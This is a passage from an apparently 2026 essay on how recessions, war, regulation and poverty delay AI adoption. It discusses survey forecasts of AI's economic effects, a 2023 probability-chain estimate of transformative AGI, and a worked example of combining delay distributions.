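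Anzoategui and colleagues do not expect every recession to do as much lasting damage as the 2008 crisis. The American technologies in their data spread most slowly in the deep recession of 1981–82, yet output recovered quickly, helped by government spending and lower interest rates, and productivity did not suffer noticeably. After 2008, with interest rates already close to zero, the Federal Reserve could do little more. In their model, inventions that firms had not yet adopted piled up after 2008, so some of the lost productivity could be recovered once firms started spending again.

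Kilian Huber's study of Germany helps separate the effect of reduced credit from that of weak sales. Commerzbank, a large German bank, cut its lending after losing money on investments abroad. Its business customers therefore lost credit for reasons unrelated to their own prospects. Huber found lasting declines in output and productivity, and linked the lower productivity to less research.

### Job advertisements in the hardest-hit cities

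Job advertisements suggest that the same recession also pushed US firms to adopt new technology. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn used a database of nearly all US vacancies posted online to compare metropolitan areas that the recession hit hard with areas it hit less. The share of advertisements with education or experience requirements rose by about five percentage points more in the hard-hit areas than in the least affected ones.

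The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, when unemployment had fallen a long way, so they probably weren't just a result of employers having more applicants to choose from. They rose most in routine office jobs, such as bookkeeping, which software can partly take over. The areas and firms that raised their requirements also tended to invest more in equipment, though this is only a correlation. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession sped up the replacement of routine work by machines and more skilled staff.

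Their results can be reconciled with those of Anzoategui and colleagues. Comparing cities cannot show whether the country as a whole adopted technology faster or slower. The technologies also differ, since a bookkeeping program costs far less than a kiln and saves labour immediately. Finally, research on rich countries by Dan Andrews and colleagues suggests that the most productive firms kept innovating after the crisis while the rest fell further behind. A recession may thus leave a few insurers with modern claims departments and many with plans they have not carried out.

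### Why digital tools spread in 2020

In 2020 many firms lost sales faster than in 2008, yet digital tools spread quickly. World Bank researchers led by Marie Apedo-Amah analysed surveys of more than 100,000 businesses in 51 countries, most of them developing countries. Of these businesses, 34 percent had increased their use of the internet, social media and digital platforms in response to the pandemic. Only 17 percent had invested in new equipment, software or digital solutions, so most of the change came from using cheap tools that already existed. The surveys probably overstate how adaptable firms were, because businesses that had closed for good were unlikely to answer.

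Some of the pandemic's shift to remote work lasted. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis surveyed more than 30,000 Americans for *Why Working from Home Will Stick* (2021). Americans worked about 5 percent of full workdays from home before the pandemic, and the survey answers implied about 20 percent after it. Later rounds put the share at roughly a quarter. Video calls had been available for years, but few firms had tried running a whole department on them until lockdowns made firms try it at the same time. Many found that it worked better than they had expected.

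The pandemic favoured technology adoption more than the 2008 crisis did. It made digital tools more useful, because customers and colleagues could not meet in person, whereas the 2008 crisis mostly made firms poorer. Credit was also easier to get. The US government lent small businesses about $800 billion and later forgave most of the loans, while in 2008 the banks themselves were in trouble. The digital tools were ready to use, so a shop could start selling through a messaging app in an afternoon, far less time than a steelworks needs to install continuous casting.

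An ordinary recession would not push firms towards AI the way the pandemic pushed them towards video calls in 2020. Firms would still feel pressure to save labour, and chatbots are as ready to use as video calls were then. An AI system that pays claims by itself is more like the steelworks, because firms would have to reorganise to use it.

### AI use in poorer economies

Developing economies are now growing more slowly on average than at any time in the past thirty years, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). They also use less AI. Microsoft estimates that 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the "Global North" and 15.4 percent in the "Global South" used a generative AI tool in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026). Its estimates for the second quarter were 28.8 and 16.2 percent,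 according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although use grew slightly faster in proportion in the South.

The gap is much wider between the richest and poorest countries. Figures in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) can be used to split this gap into parts.

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries | Ratio |
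|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the internet, 2024 | about 25% | 93% | 3.7 |
| Internet users who use ChatGPT, April 2025 | 0.7% | nearly 25% | 36 |
| People who use ChatGPT (the two rows multiplied) | about 0.2% | about 23% | about 130 |

Internet access accounts for a factor of about four of the gap. Part of the remaining 36-fold gap reflects the work people do, since the share of jobs involving tasks that AI can help with is three times as large in rich countries. That leaves a factor of about 12 for everything else, including prices, unreliable electricity, skills, language and the quality of government. The true gap is probably smaller, because the data count internet addresses, and people in rich countries often use several devices.

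This arithmetic does not show causes, because income affects every part of it. A rich country can pay for power lines and schools, and a well-run country may become rich and adopt AI for the same reasons. Other factors matter too. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1 percent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI, compared with 31.3 percent in the United States, which is at least as rich.

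Low income reduces AI use directly, because access takes up a larger share of income and the time saved is worth less. A typical smartphone costs about 60 percent of a month's income in low-income countries and 4 percent in high-income ones. If a $20 monthly subscription saves ten hours of work a month, those hours are worth $250 to an employer who pays $25 an hour and $10 to one who pays $1. Prices also seem to matter when incomes stay the same. After Kenya removed a 16 percent tax on mobile phones, purchases more than tripled, though other things may have changed at the same time.

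Lack of electricity is a more basic obstacle. Fewer than half the people in low-income countries have electricity, and about three quarters of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts. People without electricity rarely have internet access, and connecting a village to the internet would achieve little if its phones had no power.

Skills affect both whether people use AI and how much they gain from it. In a Kenyan trial, an assistant built on GPT-4 improved results for small businesses that were already doing well, but weaker businesses did worse with it than without it. In the Czech Republic, a programme that combined training with advice from other firms raised AI adoption by 26 percent without any change in the country's income.

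Language is a separate barrier. An earlier edition of Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose languages have little text for AI models to learn from, even after allowing for GDP and internet access. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) found that people in places with poorly served languages used a chatbot in English unusually often. Better models can lower this barrier without any economic growth. Microsoft gives improved abilities in Asian languages as one reason use rose quickly in South Korea, Thailand and Japan.

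The effect of state capacity is the hardest to measure. Ethiopia requires new firms to prove that they rent an office before they can get a tax number, which excludes online businesses run from home. In some countries, firms struggle to get the foreign currency they need to pay an American AI company. These obstacles plainly get in the way, but the World Bank does not estimate how much AI use they prevent.

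Established firms in developing countries are much closer to American firms in their use of AI than the population figures suggest. The World Bank surveyed firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. Twenty percent had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States. The relative gap was wider for AI agents and automated processes, at 10 percent against 24 percent. The comparison leaves out most workers in poorer countries, who work for themselves or in smaller or unregistered businesses.

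Slow growth alone does not seem to keep firms in rich countries from trying AI. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 69 percent of firms across the US, the UK, Germany and Australia used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives between November 2025 and January 2026. Germany's economy had shrunk in both 2023 and 2024. The effects on jobs and productivity were still small in all four countries.

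### What a recession would do to AI use now

AI is cheaper to start using than most of the technologies that Anzoategui and colleagues studied. An insurer that buys chatbot subscriptions for 200 clerks at $30 a month each spends $72,000 a year and needs no loan. A firm buying a kiln must pay a large sum upfront, which it may be unable to do when its bank stops lending.

But a subscription is also easier to stop. A factory that has paid for its kiln will keep using it through a recession, while the insurer has to keep deciding whether the chatbot is worth its price. Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026) reports that most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use that had exceeded its budget. Few other investments can be stopped that quickly, though Deloitte treats the delay as poor cost control.

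The strongest reason to expect AI spending to survive a recession is that AI can save labour. In August 2026, Gartner asked 150 finance executives at firms with revenue of at least $250 million how they would pay for the following year's increase in AI spending. According to IT-Online's *Enterprises risk undermining AI returns* (2026), 54 percent planned to cut administrative and sales staff and other overheads, while 46 percent had new money for it. A firm that pays for AI through cuts can keep increasing its AI budget while its sales fall.

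Gartner also found that firms often demand that AI pay for itself within 12 months, which favours small projects. If the insurer's 200 clerks each cost $50,000 a year and the chatbot saves 3 percent of their time, it saves $300,000 a year and pays for itself in three months, provided the insurer can use that time. Rebuilding the department might cost $3 million and save $2.5 million a year, starting after 18 months. It would pay for itself after 32 months and be $5.75 million ahead after five years, but fail the 12-month test. In a recession, more firms would probably apply such tests, which would delay the large gains from reorganisation.

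So far, pessimism about the economy has not stopped firms from spending. O'Bannon (2026), in *CFOs Increase Technology Investment Despite Record Low Economic Confidence*, reported in June that only 37 percent of finance leaders were optimistic about the US economy, the lowest share in the survey's 20 quarters. According to Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026), nearly four in five of the 400 chief executives surveyed said AI would remain a top investment priority for the next three years, although only 9 percent said it had transformed their organisation. Firms made these plans while the economy was still growing. No deep recession has hit the large rich economies since ChatGPT appeared, so we don't yet know how closely firms would keep to them in one.

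Surveys of general investment suggest that firms can change their plans quickly. According to PYMNTS's *CFOs Can Cut Growth Spending in 90 Days* (2026), 57 percent of finance chiefs at medium-sized firms had adjusted capital spending within three months of a change in confidence. More than half said they needed high confidence before they would expand, while 92 percent said that a moderate or smaller loss of certainty could make their firm defensive. In a recession, spending on large AI projects would therefore probably fall faster than it recovered. The effect would be stronger if a collapse in AI investment had caused the recession, because credit would then be scarce too.

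Cutting staff to pay for AI can also undermine the project. Gartner warns that firms which cut jobs before their AI systems work properly may lose the people who understand the old process. If the insurer dismisses its idle clerks in the first months of a recession, it saves their wages but loses the people who know why the old database has three codes for hail damage, along with the spare time in which it could have retrained them cheaply.

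## How forecasters count these factors

The delays described so far are too different to combine in a single measurement, so forecasters rely on judgement. Some ask experts for one overall figure, such as economic growth in 2030, and leave each expert to allow for regulation, war and recession. Others give each obstacle its own probability and multiply the probabilities.

### A survey of economists, AI experts and the public

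*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt at an overall figure. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours to complete and ran from October 2025 to the end of February 2026, so it closed just as the Iran war began.

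Participants judged how likely each of three scenarios was for the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and can compress years of research into months or days.

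The scenarios describe what AI can do. Karger and colleagues counted an ability as achieved only if AI matched a professional's reliability at no more than a professional's cost. They also told participants that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from doing work it was capable of. Participants therefore had to account for such delays in their economic forecasts, not in their choice of scenario.

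| Group | Chance of the rapid scenario | Expected US growth a year, late 2040s | The same, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist also expected growth of 2.5 percent a year to 2030, while government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0 percent. At the economists' rates, the extra percentage point of growth from rapid AI progress would make the US economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than on their main forecast. But the US grew by about 4 percent a year between 1951 and 1973, so even growth in the rapid scenario would have a precedent.

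The forecasts of AI use are a better guide to delay than the growth figures. Economists estimated that generative AI would assist about 10 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. In the rapid scenario, where AI could outdo people at most tasks by 2030 at no greater cost, they still expected it to assist only 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050.

The economists may not be typical of their profession. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished the survey, and Karger and colleagues then removed some who did not meet their criteria. The remaining economists were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers used weighting to correct for these differences. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards those rates.

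### What the experts disagree about

Karger and colleagues used each economist's forecasts to separate two kinds of disagreement from the economist's own uncertainty. Two economists may expect different growth rates because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, or because they disagree about what it would do to the economy. In the second case, both might give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, but one might expect it to bring growth of 3 percent and the other 6 percent.

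| Source of the spread in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the pace | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic effects of capable AI counts for about fifty times as much as disagreement about how soon capable AI will arrive. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that forecasters differ mainly over AI itself.

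Part of the result follows from these economists' belief that rapid progress would add about one percentage point to growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. With one point of added growth, that gap of 13 points changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If they had expected rapid progress to bring growth of 20 percent a year, the same gap would have changed expected growth by more than two points. Disagreement about dates therefore matters much more for people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI than for most economists.

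The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate counts as disagreement about the economy. This probably matters little, because the median economist's growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points.

A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its answers support the main finding. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but expected growth of 2.5 percent a year to 2030.

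### Regulation, war and recession in the written reasons

Participants explained their forecasts in writing, and Karger and colleagues ranked the themes by how often they appeared but did not publish the counts. Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth despite capable AI was slow and uneven diffusion, and they gave electricity, cars and personal computers as examples. They also cited political and demographic obstacles, such as trade wars, ageing and falling immigration, as well as limits on energy, chips and data centre construction.

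Economists mention regulation mostly as one cause of slow diffusion, and it is not among the leading themes for growth. One wrote that power plants and robots had to come first and that "regulatory hurdles will slow progress down". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter summary of the survey, lists global conflicts among the ordinary obstacles to growth, and war among the extreme outcomes that some economists feared if AI progress was rapid. Participants who worked on AI policy mentioned a possible investment bubble more often than any other group did.

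The paper prints nine explanations of growth forecasts in full, three each from the high, middle and low forecasts. At least four of the nine mention a recession, a crash or a collapse in AI spending. Only two describe regulation as slowing AI, and both come from economists who expected growth of 3.5 percent or more. One of these two left large wars and pandemics out of the forecast, considering them too unlikely before 2030. The nine explanations were chosen for their quality, so they are not a fair sample, but they show that a median can hide very different treatments of the same risk, as when one participant lowers the forecast a little for a possible war and another ignores it.

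One of the survey's policy questions comes closer to testing the effect of slow permits. Economists considered a federal programme that would spend about $120 billion a year on AI, pay for it with a sales tax, and speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power plants. They expected it to add about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. This suggests they do not see a lack of money and slow permits as the main constraints on AI, though the tax would also reduce growth and the estimate covers the programme as a whole.

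### A chain of probabilities from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) treated each obstacle separately in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a paper written for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would all have to go right by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

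Five of the ten were technical or industrial, such as inventing the algorithms, building cheap robots and expanding the production of chips and power. The other five were about avoiding trouble. They put the chance of avoiding derailment by regulation at 70 percent, by war at 70 percent, by pandemics at 90 percent and by a severe depression at 95 percent. Multiplied together, these give

0.70 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.42.

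The paper also gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding delays that AI itself might cause, which lowers the combined chance that nothing derails AI to 38 percent. Multiplying that by the chance of completing all five technical steps, about 1.1 percent, gives a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Most of the pessimism comes from the technical steps, since the estimate would be only about 1 percent even if nothing could derail AI.

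Critics objected that the dangers are not independent. A war over Taiwan could cause a depression, and a government at war might suspend regulation. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct if each one takes the earlier steps into account, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders intended, but this is hard to do by intuition, and the result depends heavily on it. With the same four probabilities, the chance of avoiding all four dangers could be as high as 70 percent if war and regulation only ever caused derailment together and the smaller dangers occurred only in those same cases. It could be as low as 25 percent if no two dangers ever occurred together.

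Another objection is that a war or a depression usually delays a technology without preventing it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allowed for this. They expected the loss of TSMC to cause a delay of a few years, and thought this might have an even chance of pushing AGI past 2043 if it was otherwise due in the five or ten years before then. They also gave higher odds of AGI by 2100. But their 0.4 percent estimate counts AGI arriving in 2044 the same as AGI never arriving, so it is of little use to anyone who wants to know how long a war would delay AI.

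Long chains of steps also tend to give low probabilities. Few people will say that an uncertain step is 99 percent likely, and ten steps at a cautious 90 percent each give only 35 percent. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 percent. Trump won the nomination. One surprise does not prove a method wrong, but it illustrates how an estimate can come out too low if success at one stage does not raise the odds for the next. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chances in the fourth should rise. Similarly, if people have invented AGI algorithms, they have probably also found investors willing to pay for chip factories.

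### What has happened since 2023

Regulation and war, two of the dangers on the 2023 list, have since arrived in a mild form. The EU passed its AI Act and then postponed the heaviest obligations, and the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading model for 19 days. The Iran war closed the Strait of Hormuz, but TSMC's sales kept growing. There has been no new pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 and no depression. A list of yes-or-no events can't easily represent a war that raises helium prices and delays some data centres in the Gulf.

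Progress in AI itself has sped up. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that leading models succeed at in about half of attempts. In 2025 it reported that this task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster in 2024.

The forecast has not been proven wrong, since the 2043 deadline is still 17 years away and the 2023 definition also requires cheap robots and far more chips and electricity. But its probabilities for the software steps now look too low. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60 percent chance of inventing the algorithms and a 40 percent chance of finding a way for AI to learn faster than people. Raising both to 95 percent and leaving the rest unchanged lifts the overall probability only from 0.4 to 1.5 percent.

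Faster progress also makes delays less likely to matter, so a forecaster who raises the odds for software should also raise the odds of avoiding derailment. Suppose AGI needs 14 more years of work at the old pace and would arrive in 2040. A war that delays it by four years pushes it to 2044, past the deadline. If the work goes twice as fast, AGI would arrive in 2033, and the same four-year delay pushes it only to 2037.

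Faster research shortens the wait much less for an insurer. Suppose developers need 24 months to build a model good enough to settle claims alone, and the insurer then needs 36 months to put it into use. Doubling the pace of research cuts the wait from 60 months to 48. Deployment then accounts for three quarters of the wait, up from three fifths.

### Counting delays in months

A better method replaces each yes or no with a range of possible delays and gives each delay a probability. It then combines the delays according to which steps must finish before others can start, as in a project plan. The following example uses the insurer again, with invented numbers.

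| Step | No delay | Shorter delay | Longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 60% | 12 months (30%) | 24 months (10%) |
| Permission | 50% | 6 months (30%) | 12 months (20%) |
| Reorganisation, if a recession hits | 80% | 12 months (20%) | none |

The insurer can seek permission while its supplier waits for computing power, so only the longer of those two delays counts. Reorganisation comes afterwards, so any delay to it adds to the total. For example, if the wait for computing power is 12 months, the wait for permission is 6 months and a recession delays reorganisation by 12 months, the total delay is 12 + 12 = 24 months.

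The first column below shows the results of working through every combination. The second shows the results if a recession also makes lenders withdraw from data centres, so that long waits for computing power happen only in recessions. The overall probability of each delay in each step is the same in both columns.

| Total delay | If the delays are independent | If a recession also delays computing power |
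|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 28% |
| 6 months | 14% | 17% |
| 12 months | 40% | 37% |
| 18 months | 4% | 1% |
| 24 months | 16% | 7% |
| 36 months | 2% | 10% |

The distribution of possible delays shows a 78 percent chance that the project is delayed by a year or less. A yes-or-no chain would make the project look in serious trouble, because it gives only the 24 percent chance that all three steps go to plan (60 × 50 × 80 percent). The average delay is about 11 months, less than the 12.6 months found by adding the three steps' average delays, because the waits for computing power and permission overlap.

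Linking the delays leaves the average unchanged but makes the extremes more common. The insurer is more likely to face no delay, but also more likely to wait three years. If it can survive a delay of two years but not three, its risk of failure rises from 2 to 10 percent. Forecasters who looked only at the average would miss this, so they have good reason to ask which obstacles share a cause.

By the same calculation, removing the delays in computing power would help the insurer most, saving 4.3 months on average. Removing every delay in permission would save only about 2.5 months, although permission on its own causes an average delay of 4.2 months. Reforming the permission process would save more if the supply of computing power improved first.

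Forecasters have some real inputs for such a model, but most are rough. Research on past technologies suggests that a slump like the one in the last section's example delays adoption by 5 to 19 months, and the computing-stock calculation for Taiwan gives a delay of about a year if most chips are lost for two years. Both are estimates of how long a delay would last once a slump or war had started, so a forecaster would still have to guess the chance of either. For regulation, there is better evidence on releases held up by weeks or months than on projects that firms never started, which have no delay in months to put in the table.
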